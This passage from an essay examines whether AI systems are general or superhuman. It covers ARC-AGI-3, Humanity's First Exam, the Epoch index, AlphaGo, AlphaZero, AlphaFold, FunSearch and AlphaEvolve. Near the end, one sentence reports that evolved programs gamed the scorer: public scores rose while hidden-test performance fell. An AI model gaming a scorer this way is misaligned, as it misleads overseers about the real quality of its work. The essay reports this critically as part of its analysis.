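The other thing to check is working time. Suppose twenty mathematicians have each spent fifty days on a problem, or 1,000 days in total. A company then runs 10,000 copies of a model for three days, and each copy does ten times as much reasoning per day as a person. Together, the copies have done the equivalent of 300,000 days of human reasoning. The model may make much less progress than the mathematicians per equivalent day and still solve the problem first.

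A developer could answer most of these doubts by naming the problems in advance and publishing every attempt along with its cost. Human effort is harder to reconstruct, since mathematicians rarely record how much time they spent on failed attempts.

### Fast and patient, or smarter

Some people would say that the machine in the last example is merely fast and patient, not smarter than a mathematician. This objection has some merit, because a large amount of ordinary effort does not always add up to excellent work. In 1999, for example, Kasparov beat a team of more than 50,000 people who voted on each chess move over the internet. A machine that solves one problem through sheer quantity of effort may therefore be unable to solve the next.

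One reply is that only results count. A theorem is equally true and useful whether its finder had a flash of insight or tried a million dead ends. Morris and colleagues take this view, defining their levels by what a system can do, not how it does it. Chess players also accept it, and count Stockfish's wins in full even though it examines millions of positions a second. Speed matters too. The twenty mathematicians would each need about sixty working years to put in 300,000 days in total, so in practice they would never do it.

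The reply seems right about the word "superhuman", as long as one says in what respect the machine is better. The objection matters more for forecasting, because under Gowers's formula a system that relies on quantity gains little from extra speed.

Benson-Tilsen cannot easily use the objection to defend his claim, because the searches and poems on his own list are superhuman mainly in speed. A proof that takes a machine three days and would have taken twenty specialists sixty years easily meets that standard.

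## How to tell whether a system is general

A system can be general in at least three senses. It may succeed at many tasks, learn unfamiliar tasks efficiently, or apply one understanding in different domains. People who disagree about whether today's AI is general often have different senses in mind, and a good test for one sense can be nearly useless for another.

### Success over many tasks

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, give the best-known mathematical definition based on many tasks. They take intelligence to be "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and express it as a weighted sum:

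Υ(π) = Σ 2^(-K(μ)) × V(π, μ).

Here π is the agent, which chooses each action based on everything that has happened so far. Each μ is an environment, such as a game or a puzzle, which responds to every action with an observation and a reward. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight in the sum. The sum covers every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.

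Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence gives more weight to simpler environments, so one that takes 10 bits to describe counts 1,024 times as much as one that takes 20. Deep Blue scores very low because chess is only one fairly complex environment, and Deep Blue is useless in nearly all the others. Legg and Hutter argue that even a crude program that records which actions have led to reward, and usually repeats the best one, would score higher.

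The weights follow Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Intelligence tests already rely on it. The expected continuation of 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The weights favor the simplest environments so heavily that a system that kept losing at trivial games might do badly even if it could design vaccines.

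Nobody can compute the score exactly, because no program can find the Kolmogorov complexity of every environment. Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that this makes the definition hard to turn into a practical test. Researchers usually test systems on a large collection of tasks instead and combine the results.

### Efficiency in learning

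François Chollet, who designed the ARC-AGI puzzles, argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill is the wrong thing to measure, however many tasks it covers, because developers can produce it with enough built-in knowledge or training data. We can infer that a person who plays chess well has some general ability, because nobody is born knowing chess and the player must have learned it with abilities that are useful elsewhere. This inference fails for a chess program, because its developers may have given it everything it needs for chess and nothing else.

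Chollet therefore defines intelligence as efficiency in turning prior knowledge and experience into new skills. For each task in a chosen range, the formula multiplies the value of the skill by

generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

and then averages over the tasks. All three quantities are relative to the length of the shortest program that solves the task. Priors are the share of that solution already in the system at the start. Experience is the relevant new information that the system receives while learning. Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution that is still missing after one has combined the starting system with the simplest program that fits the training examples.

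Suppose two systems both have priors of 0.2 and reach the same skill at a game with a generalisation difficulty of 0.5. If one needs experience of 0.3, its fraction is 0.5/0.5 = 1. If the other learns slowly and needs 2.3, its fraction is 0.5/2.5 = 0.2. The quick learner is five times as intelligent with respect to this game, even though both now play equally well.

Under this definition, generality is a matter of degree and always relative to a range of tasks. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that a definition based on performance may be so loose that existing systems easily meet it, while one based on learning may end up measuring skill at one kind of abstract puzzle.

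### One understanding in different domains

Benson-Tilsen calls a performance general only if it reflects understanding that applies across domains. For example, someone who understands how heat diffuses along a metal bar can use essentially the same equation to price a stock option, as economists did in the 1970s. Someone else might learn the two calculations as separate recipes and get both right without noticing that they are related.

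Neither of the other definitions requires a system to connect knowledge from different fields. Legg and Hutter's formula counts only results, so a vast collection of unrelated programs, with a switch to choose among them, could score well. Chollet's formal model even assumes, for simplicity, that a system carries nothing over from one task to the next, though Chollet notes that one could extend the model. A quick learner that forgot everything between tasks could be highly intelligent by this definition and never use chemistry to solve a problem in biology.

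Breadth is especially weak evidence of shared understanding in language models, because their training text covers so many fields. A model that does well in fifty university exams may be applying one understanding to all fifty subjects, or it may have learned a separate skill for each from textbooks, and its marks could be the same either way. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026), which Chollet co-founded, leans towards the second explanation in *ARC-AGI-3*. It observes that reasoning models can automate a field if they have enough knowledge of it and exact feedback on their answers, and concludes that their reasoning depends on knowledge of the field in a way that human reasoning does not.

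A test that looks unfamiliar may still resemble material the model saw in training. When the foundation gave Google's Gemini 3 some of the older ARC-AGI puzzles as grids of numbers, without naming the test or mentioning colours, the model's written reasoning used the correct colour for each number. The foundation infers that the model had seen a good deal of ARC-AGI data in training.

### Evidence of shared understanding

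Better evidence would start with the same trained weights (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) succeeding in distant fields. But one network can hold separate skills, such as chess and Latin, without one helping the other. To test whether skills transfer between fields, developers could train two copies of a model, give only one of them extra training in physics, and test both on economics. If the copy with more physics did better, some of what it learned from physics would have carried over.

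The same-performance reading requires evidence of generality from a single piece of work. A solution can provide this by using an idea from a distant field, as OpenAI's disproof of the geometry conjecture did with number theory. The evidence is weaker if someone had already published the connection, or if the system tried thousands of combinations and a checker picked the one that worked. It is stronger if the system had to adapt the idea considerably.

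A general system should also still succeed when the problem changes. Legg and Hutter note that Kasparov would still be a formidable player if the rules of chess changed, whereas Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers had done a lot of work. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) recommends testing this with ARC-AGI tasks, which researchers can vary in controlled ways, but treats them as a diagnostic tool and not as a definition of reasoning. Renaming the people in a puzzle can reveal that a system has memorised the wording, but testing whether it grasps the puzzle's logic requires changing that logic.

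### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, measures how efficiently a system learns an unfamiliar game. It has 135 small turn-based games, 110 of them private. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or select a cell. The player gets no instructions, so has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning. The games avoid words, numbers and cultural symbols and require only basic notions such as objects, symmetry and gravity.

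Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them finished. On this basis, it says that humans can solve 100% of the games, which does not mean that a typical person can solve them all.

If a fairly good human player needs *h* actions to finish a level and the AI needs *a*, the AI scores (*h*/*a*)^2 for that level, up to a cap slightly above the human level. Taking twice as many actions as the human gives 25%, and taking ten times as many gives 1%. Later levels have more weight, and an unfinished level scores zero. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a system can reason for any length of time before each move without lowering its score.

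At launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 led the official leaderboard with 0.50%, followed by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro with 0.40% and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with 0.20%. The foundation stops a run at five times the human number of actions, so any finished level should earn roughly 4% or more. These models therefore cannot have finished much beyond the opening levels, which serve as tutorials.

By November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 79% on the standard set-up, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported that month in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. His *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* quotes ARC Prize results in which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard set-up and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models. A system that scored 79% on every level would take about an eighth more actions than the human baseline, but a system could also average 79% by playing most games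 excellently and failing a few.

The foundation separated the two kinds of set-up because human preparation can raise a system's score without making the system more general. In early tests, a set-up that researchers had built by hand raised Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one public game but left it at 0.0% on another. An adapted set-up does not necessarily contain hints about the games, but 70.3% is still the safer figure for GPT-6.2 Astra's own generality.

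ARC-AGI-3 measures only part of Chollet's definition. It counts the actions a system takes in a game but doesn't account for the system's prior knowledge and training. If a developer trained a model on thousands of similar games, some of the model's score would come from that training. The foundation tries to limit this by making the private games unlike the public ones.

There is also a dispute about what makes the games hard. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that perception, not planning, determines the results. The foundation, which designed the games to test reasoning, cites the 97.1% as evidence that models can read the grids well enough. If perception is the main obstacle, part of the rise since March may come from models reading the grids better rather than learning faster.

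### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI models that answer easy questions correctly still do so when the questions are repeated or slightly changed. One question asks how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The 544 questions form 136 families, each with an original and three variants that change details such as names or layout but require the same ability. Eighteen models answered every question six times, without tools.

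On a single try, the five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time. The team also estimated how often a model would answer all four versions correctly on four tries each, or 16 correct answers in a row. The same five models averaged 85.8% on this measure, ranging from 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Small error rates compound quickly, as they would in a job with ten steps. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind on the stricter measure.

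The team kept only questions that at least one model on a test panel had answered wrongly, which biased the set against the models. A list of open mathematical problems has the opposite bias. The gap also does not show that models are less reliable than people. Individual human raters averaged 90.8% on the original questions in the final set, below the best models' single-try accuracy, and the team did not ask them to repeat the questions or try the variants. If a person with 90.8% accuracy made errors independently, they would get 16 answers in a row right only about 21% of the time. Human errors are not independent, so the true figure could be quite different.

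We can learn more about generality from the pattern of errors. A model that lacked an ability should fail most versions of a question that needs it. But in 61% to 85% of the families where one of the twelve best models made any error, it erred on only one version and answered the other three correctly every time. The models mostly had the ability, but a small change to the question could still make them fail. In one family about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. They got it wrong in 78 of 108 tries, compared with 11 failures on the other three versions combined. In 8% of wrong answers, the model solved the well-known version of an altered puzzle or accepted a false premise, as one would expect from rote learning.

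Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Models mostly misjudged positions and directions or miscounted objects, and extra reasoning hardly helped. Reducing Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low cut its score on the strict measure by 42.4 points for mathematics and algorithms but by only 3.1 for vision. People showed the opposite pattern to the models, doing best on vision and worst on mathematics. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions that ordinary people can answer reliably, also found consistent weaknesses in models. Poor vision limits the range of tasks a model can do, but it doesn't show that the model's understanding of other things is shallow.

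### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research group Epoch AI merges many benchmarks into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The statistical method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* by Ho and colleagues (2025). It gives each model one capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a steepness *a*. The model's expected score on the benchmark is then

1/(1 + e^(-*a*(*C* - *D*))).

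This is the same S-shaped curve as in the Elo system, with benchmarks in place of opponents. It lets Epoch compare models that have never taken the same test, as long as other models link the tests. In *The Epoch Brief* of November 11, 2026, Epoch gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record 174, five points above GPT-6 Astra. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so five points is roughly four months of progress.

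The method assumes that one number is enough to predict a model's score on every benchmark, apart from noise, so it cannot represent a model that is good at algebra and bad at pictures. Later in November, Epoch reported that GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with Fable 5.2. But Fable 5.2 leads by almost nine points on the standard version of ARC-AGI-3 and trails on the vision questions in Humanity's First Exam, where it scores 62.4% to Astra's 90.2% on the strict measure.

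The index is still useful because scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together. A shared understanding inside the models could explain this, but so could developers adding data, computing power and training in many fields at once, which would raise all the scores even if the skills were unrelated.

### Whether people are general

Some researchers would drop the word "general" altogether. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun, argue that even people are not general. They say evolution made people good at what survival required, and that people mistake this for generality because they cannot see their own blind spots. Magnus Carlsen, for example, is good at chess only by human standards.

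They also argue that specialised systems will outperform general ones. They cite the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no learning method is best for every possible problem, and they expect a system that both predicts protein structures and folds laundry to be worse at each than a specialist. Even apparently general models often send each query to specialised parts of the network. They propose that the field aim for "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which could learn to exceed people at anything people can do, as well as learn useful tasks that people cannot do, and they would measure it by how fast it learns.

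Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a brain can learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answered that real people have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

That is true, but it counts only against universality, and a system can be general without being universal. Most of the possible problems that people cannot handle have no useful structure, and nobody would want to solve them. The theorem matters little for problems that do share structure, and the paper accepts that training on several related tasks can help. The paper's own standard also keeps much of what people usually mean by "general", since it requires a system to be able to learn every human task. Speed of learning is worth measuring, but one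 still has to specify the range of tasks.

### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, keep the idea of general intelligence but deny that it can be measured on a single scale. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. The possible goals and environments are very numerous, and no way of sorting and weighting them is uniquely correct, so two equally plausible formulas might give the same system very different scores.

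They call AI a "strange" intelligence because it combines superhuman abilities with errors that few people would make. They conclude that a ridiculous mistake on one task does not show that a system lacks general intelligence, just as optical illusions do not show that people lack it. A high IQ test score also does not show that a system has the wider abilities that such a score may indicate in people. Both warnings apply to Humanity's First Exam, where models and people found different questions hard.

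The argument is a convincing case against treating any single number as the true amount of intelligence, but it does not rule out all rankings. If one system is at least as good as another at everything, it ranks at least as high whatever the weights. GPT-6.2 Astra had the best or joint best score on the strict measure in all four broad categories of Humanity's First Exam, so no weighting of those categories could put another model ahead of it. The order of Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Hydrogen does depend on the weights, because Hydrogen was ten points better at mathematics and algorithms but more than fourteen points worse at vision.

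A scale can be informative even if its weights are somewhat arbitrary. Economists disagree about which goods belong in a price index, but the index still shows whether prices have doubled. Chilson and Schwitzgebel themselves say that a single scale loses a great deal of information to the extent that different abilities are weakly correlated. Researchers can measure how strongly abilities are correlated in AI systems.

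### How general the models of late 2026 are

The case that a system is general is strongest if "general" means succeeding at many tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra scored at least 88.9% on the strict measure in every broad category of Humanity's First Exam, and it can learn new games. But these tasks all take place on a screen, and they are a tiny sample of the environments in Legg and Hutter's sum.

If "general" means learning efficiently, whether a system is general depends on whether its training counts. In a new game, the best models now don't need many more actions than a fairly good human player. But they have already had far more training than a person could get through in a lifetime, and Chollet's definition includes that experience. One could argue that training is like evolution, which also prepared people before they were born, but Chollet thinks evolution could pass on only a limited amount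 of information, most of it about very stable features of the world and much of it shared with other primates. On that view, the models are still inefficient learners overall, even if they pick up a new game quickly.

These measurements provide little evidence about shared understanding, partly by design. ARC-AGI-3 excludes outside knowledge, so a system can't bring an idea from one field into another. Each original question in Humanity's First Exam targets a single ability. The variants test whether a model still succeeds after small changes, which it usually does, but they stay within one kind of task. The Epoch index combines scores regardless of how a model achieved them. A model could therefore do well on all three without being general in Benson-Tilsen's sense. Mistakes such as miscounting the coffee mugs don't rule out that kind of understanding either.

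## Specialised systems and search programs

Benson-Tilsen's leading examples, AlphaFold and the "other Alphas", fit the two-of-three claim best. DeepMind's game-playing and protein-folding systems have produced results that were new and better than people could manage, but each trained network does only one kind of task. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve are harder to classify because they put a language model inside a search program, and it is not obvious which part is responsible for a discovery.

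### AlphaGo and move 37

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 by 19 grid, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. There are too many possible games for a program to examine them all. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* describes how AlphaGo narrows the search with two neural networks. Given a position, the policy network suggests moves and the value network predicts who will win. A search program follows the most promising moves some way ahead and picks the one that leads to the best positions. AlphaGo first learned from thousands of games between human experts and then improved by playing against versions of itself.

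In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, who had won 18 world titles, by four games to one. Hassabis (2026) recalls in *From games to biology and beyond* that AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game was so odd that professional commentators at first took it for a mistake. About a hundred moves later, the stone was in exactly the right place. Fan Hui, a European champion who had lost 5-0 to AlphaGo the previous October, explained on Google Arts & Culture that AlphaGo had calculated a one in ten thousand chance that a human player would choose the move.

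Before move 37, about 325 points were empty. By AlphaGo's estimate, someone choosing among them at random would have been roughly thirty times as likely to play the move as an expert was. The move was therefore hard for experts to find because of what they had learned, not because there were too many options. If we measure a hint by its improbability, as one revised version of Gowers's hint length does, telling an expert the move would have been a hint of about 13 bits. The estimate also suggests that AlphaGo did not find the move by imitating people.

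Lee said the move convinced him that AlphaGo, which he had thought was "merely a machine", was surely creative. Two games later, Lee played an equally improbable move and won that game. A surprising move therefore isn't superhuman in itself, and AlphaGo was superhuman because it won the match.

AlphaGo's Move 37 was new, useful and part of a superhuman performance. In Boden's terms it was exploration, because it did not change the rules of Go. Hassabis sets a higher standard for true invention, which is to create a game as deep and elegant as Go. AlphaGo was also not general, since it could only play Go.

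### One method, three networks

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, which learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) without any human games. Its network takes a position and returns **p**, a list of probabilities for the possible moves, and *v*, a forecast of the result between -1 for a loss and +1 for a win. A search then simulates many continuations, favouring moves that the network rates highly but also trying moves that the search has explored less. The number of times the search visits each move determines a second, usually better list of probabilities, **π**.

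AlphaZero plays whole games against itself in this way. Training then adjusts the network to reduce

(*z* - *v*)² - **π** · log **p**,

plus a small term that keeps the network's weights from growing too large. Here *z* is the actual result of the game, so the first part penalises wrong forecasts. The second part is smallest when the network's probabilities match those from the search. Suppose the network gives a queen sacrifice a probability of 2%, but the search discovers that it wins and raises this to 60%. Training moves the network towards 60%, so the next search starts from a better guess.

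In matches of 100 games each, AlphaZero beat the chess program Stockfish with 28 wins and 72 draws, and the shogi program Elmo with 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses. It also beat an earlier version of AlphaGo by 60 games to 40. Stockfish examined 70 million positions a second and AlphaZero only 80,000, so AlphaZero's advantage did not come from searching more positions.

The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) credits AlphaZero as the first program to show that a program can be both general and strong. That is true of the method, since Silver and colleagues used the same network design and nearly the same settings for chess, shogi and Go. But they trained a separate network for each game, and the chess network could not play Go. Benson-Tilsen makes the same distinction, describing training methods as general but not the "Alphas" themselves.

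The method also needs many examples to learn. Each network trained for 700,000 steps of 4,096 positions each, or nearly 2.9 billion positions, counting repeats. A person who studied one position a second for eight hours a day would need more than 270 years to see that many.

Much of what AlphaZero worked out for itself was already known to humans, so it was not novel. Silver and colleagues found that it independently discovered the twelve most popular human chess openings. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts can be recovered from its trained network, although it was never trained on human games.

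### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

The same network might also contain concepts that people lack. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for such concepts and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

Researchers studying AlphaZero represented a concept as a direction in the network's internal activity, meaning a pattern that can be stronger or weaker in a given position. To find one, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search chose with lines it rejected. They looked for a simple pattern that was consistently stronger in the chosen line, or consistently weaker if the plan was to avoid something.

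Most of the patterns were not useful, so the team filtered them in two ways. They first tested whether an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero could learn each concept from example positions and apply it to new ones, which removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then checked whether the internal patterns from AlphaZero's games could account for a concept better than those from human games, which removed 27.1% of the rest.

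Each grandmaster solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four improved, from 0 to 5 out of 12, from 4 to 7 out of 12, from 3 to 5 out of 12, and from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15. Their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

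In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed the bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first attacked with the bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreated it to the same square. The pawn move weakened Black's king just enough for White to give up the queen several moves later and come out better.

This is suggestive evidence from a very small study. An answer counted as "correct" if it agreed with AlphaZero, the second set of puzzles may have been easier, and the grandmasters may only have learned to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge the last two problems, though they note that players at this level look for strange moves anyway.

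If the grandmasters did learn the concepts, AlphaZero comes close to the RAND commentary's standard for discovery, a new concept that people can grasp and build on. But nobody could explain these concepts in words, and Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't clear what the examples of one concept have in common. The concepts also seem to be new combinations of familiar chess ideas. A grandmaster who learned to regroup before attacking might see a use for the idea in business or war, but the chess network can't apply it outside chess.

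### AlphaFold

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. AlphaFold 2, the 2020 version, takes as input the protein's amino acid sequence and the sequences of related proteins, many of them from other species. It can also use the known structures of similar proteins.

The related sequences contain clues about a protein's shape. Suppose the 12th and 80th amino acids touch in the folded protein. If a mutation makes the 12th larger, the protein may stop working unless the 80th becomes smaller. The two therefore tend to change together across thousands of species, which suggests they are close in space even though they are far apart in the chain. AlphaFold learned from measured structures to predict a shape from such patterns. It returns a position for each atom and an estimate of how reliable each part of the prediction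 is.

DeepMind entered AlphaFold 2 in CASP14, the 2020 round of a contest to predict protein structures that laboratories have measured but not yet published. AlphaFold 2's median score was 92.4 out of 100. Its developers reported in Nature the following year that its median error in the position of the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom (about 1.4 ångströms). The next best method had a median error of 2.8 ångströms.

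AlphaFold's public database of predictions now covers more than 200 million proteins, as King (2026) notes in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*. AlphaFold 3, from 2024, also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. Jedlička (2026), in *Quo Vadis?*, sees the successive versions as part of a broader shift from narrow systems towards more universal ones. The later versions cover more kinds of molecule, but their task is still to predict a structure.

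AlphaFold 2 is much less accurate when a protein has few known relatives, and it usually predicts only one shape for a protein that switches between several. AlphaFold 3 sometimes predicts overlapping atoms, the mirror image of the right molecule, or a definite structure for a part of a protein that has no fixed shape.

A predicted structure is novel by Benson-Tilsen's definition, because nobody had it before and biologists can use it. But a pocket calculator that multiplies two random numbers also gives an answer that probably nobody has seen, and AlphaFold, like the calculator, applies a fixed procedure to a new input. The larger novelty was the procedure itself, which was better than any earlier one for proteins. It came from DeepMind's researchers and the training process, not from any one of the 200 million predictions.

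King likewise says that in predictive systems generally, people choose the problem, the training data, the form of the answer and the measure of success. The system does not decide which question to ask, propose an explanation or design an experiment to test it. Hassabis, who shared a Nobel prize for his work on AlphaFold, calls DeepMind's scientific models "highly specialized" and says that fundamental breakthroughs will need general systems that find connections between subjects. Benson-Tilsen uses "general" in a similar sense.

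### FunSearch and the cap set problem

FunSearch, which DeepMind published in late 2023, applied a language model to a problem that resembles the card game Set. Each of the game's 81 cards has four features, such as colour and shape, and each feature has three possible values. Three cards form a "set" if each feature is either the same on all three or different on all three. Mathematicians call a collection that contains no set a cap set, and the largest one in the game has 20 cards. They also look for the largest cap set when the cards have more features. With eight features (dimension 8), there are 6,561 cards, and nobody knows the maximum. The largest cap set that people had found contained 496 cards, and FunSearch found one with 512.

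The language model wrote a short function that gives every card a priority, rather than listing the cards itself. A fixed, human-written program then went through the cards in order of priority and kept each one that did not complete a set. The function's score was the number of cards kept. FunSearch saved the best functions, showed some of them to the model, asked for a better one, and repeated this many times.

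*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) compares FunSearch with its successor. FunSearch evolved only 10 to 20 lines of code, needed millions of attempts from a small model, and gained nothing from a larger one. This suggests that much of FunSearch's success came from the number of attempts and the scorer. Still, the cap set it found was new and better than any that people had found.

A commenter on Demski's post about whether language models have insights says this was "not a hugely important problem", but that mathematicians were already interested in it. The commenter adds that the result wasn't particularly easy to find, since it has not been easy to reproduce in later attempts with other models and search programs.

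### AlphaEvolve and the 48 multiplications

AlphaEvolve, from May 2025, can improve whole files of code in any programming language. The user supplies a starting program, a function that scores programs, and any background notes. AlphaEvolve picks an earlier program from its database, along with a few others for inspiration, and asks a language model to suggest edits. It runs the edited program, scores it and adds it to the database. The original version used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash for many quick suggestions and Gemini 2.0 Pro for fewer, better ones.

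AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices, which are grids of numbers, using 48 multiplications. It works for complex numbers, which extend ordinary numbers to include the square root of -1. The textbook method takes 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8. Treating a 4×4 matrix as a 2×2 grid of smaller blocks and applying Strassen's method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49.

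The saving of one multiplication in 49 compounds when one applies the scheme to blocks of blocks. Multiplying two matrices with 1,024 rows and columns involves five levels, so the scheme needs (48/49)^5 times as many multiplications as Strassen's method, or about 10% fewer.

Earlier work qualifies the claim that AlphaEvolve broke a 56-year-old record. In 2022 a specialised DeepMind system found a scheme with only 47 multiplications, but it works only in an arithmetic with two numbers, where 1 + 1 = 0. Some older schemes also used fewer than 49. Abraham Waksman published one in 1970 that takes 46, but it relies on *xy* being equal to *yx*. This is true of numbers but not of matrices in general, so the scheme doesn't work on blocks. Novikov and colleagues mention the 2022 result and note in a footnote that some schemes cannot be applied to blocks.

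In June 2025 Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic improved the scheme so that it no longer needs complex numbers but still takes 48 multiplications. The original result was therefore new and good enough for experts to build on, though narrower than headlines about faster matrix multiplication implied.

AlphaEvolve found the 48-step scheme by improving a program that searches for such schemes. The program starts with random numbers and adjusts them step by step, much as developers train a neural network. The researchers had supplied a simple working version. Over 15 rounds of edits, the language model added random noise to help the search escape dead ends, varied some settings in cycles, and introduced a penalty for entries that were not whole numbers or halves. The researchers had asked in the prompt for nearly whole numbers.

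### Sixty-seven mathematical problems

Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, including the mathematician Terence Tao, tested AlphaEvolve on 67 problems in several branches of mathematics (*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, 2025). AlphaEvolve matched the best known answer in most cases, improved on it in several, and fell short in others.

The improvements vary greatly in size. Novikov and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve beat the record on about 20% of a first set of just over 50 problems. In 11 dimensions, it arranged 593 spheres so that they all touch a central sphere of the same size, one more than the previous record. For an Erdős problem about overlapping sets of numbers, it lowered an upper bound from 0.380926 to 0.380924. Both results are novel, but neither seems to contain a new idea that mathematicians could use elsewhere.

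The results were more interesting when the team asked for a construction that would work for every size of a problem, not just one. AlphaEvolve found such a construction for a version of the Kakeya problem, which asks for the smallest set of points that contains a line in every direction. Another Google system, Deep Think, proved that the construction works, and a third, AlphaProof, put the proof into Lean. AlphaEvolve's construction for a related problem inspired Tao to write a new paper.

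Georgiev and colleagues concede that experts could probably have matched some of the improvements with traditional methods. They consider scale the main advantage, since setting up a problem took at most a few hours on average. By contrast, *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts worked for many months to discover the hidden constraints and scoring rules that would guide AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. The two accounts may be compatible if most of the effort goes into learning how to pose a kind of problem, after which further examples are quick to set up.

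### Which component earns the credit

If the model, the search, the scorer and the people all contribute to a result, its novelty may come from one of them and its generality from another.

| System | Source of candidates | How the system selects | What people supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Network trained on one game | Search guided by the network's forecasts | Rules of the game, training method |
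| AlphaFold | Network trained on protein structures | Mostly direct prediction, with confidence estimates | Sequences, measured structures |
| FunSearch | Language model trained on code | Score of each function | Problem, scorer, most of the program |
| AlphaEvolve | General-purpose language models | Score of each program | Problem, scorer, starting program, advice |

Novikov and colleagues tested how much AlphaEvolve's components contribute to its performance on matrix multiplication by removing components and comparing the results. Results got worse when they used only a small model, left out the background information, or gave the model the same starting program every time instead of letting it build on earlier successes.

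Such tests show that a component matters, but they cannot divide the credit between components. Suppose the full system solves ten problems, but only three with a weaker model and only two without the evolutionary search. The stronger model seems to account for seven successes and the search for eight. These add up to more than ten because at least five of the successes needed both.

The model matters more on some problems than on others. Georgiev and colleagues compared an expensive model with a much cheaper one. On a fairly simple problem, the cheaper model needed about twice as many calls but could still beat the published record for a few dollars. On a harder problem, it never found the most elaborate constructions. The choice of search program may matter less than the choice of model. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source program that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results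 on five of nine benchmarks, although AlphaEvolve was not run under the same conditions.

A model can improve a program's score without producing a new idea. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) recorded 121 runs of four systems similar to AlphaEvolve. The most common edits adjusted numerical settings, though structural changes were more likely to help. About 30% of the lines the models added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier. Each run had 100 rounds, but the best program was typically four to six edits away from the starting one. Some programs also adapted to the scorer instead of the task. In one programming contest, a solution's public score rose while its rating on hidden tests fell by 1,610 points.

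A scorer that can detect partial progress greatly reduces the number of suggestions a search needs. Suppose only one suggestion in a hundred is an improvement, and a result needs 15 improvements in a row. If the scorer can detect each improvement, the system needs about 1,500 suggestions. If it can detect only the finished result, the system needs about 100^15, or 10^30. In Gowers's terms, the scorer breaks one very long hint into 15 short ones. This helps explain why Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve excels when the score rises smoothly towards a solution and sometimes struggles when it does not. The score gives much less guidance in the search for a proof of a conjecture if an incomplete proof counts for nothing.

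People also contributed a good deal. Most of the discoveries in the first AlphaEvolve study were on problems that Tao and Javier Gómez-Serrano had suggested, and the two also advised on how to formulate them. This alone shouldn't disqualify the system, because mathematicians often work on problems that other people posed and still get credit for solving them. The starting program and the scorer help more, since they may already contain the main approach.

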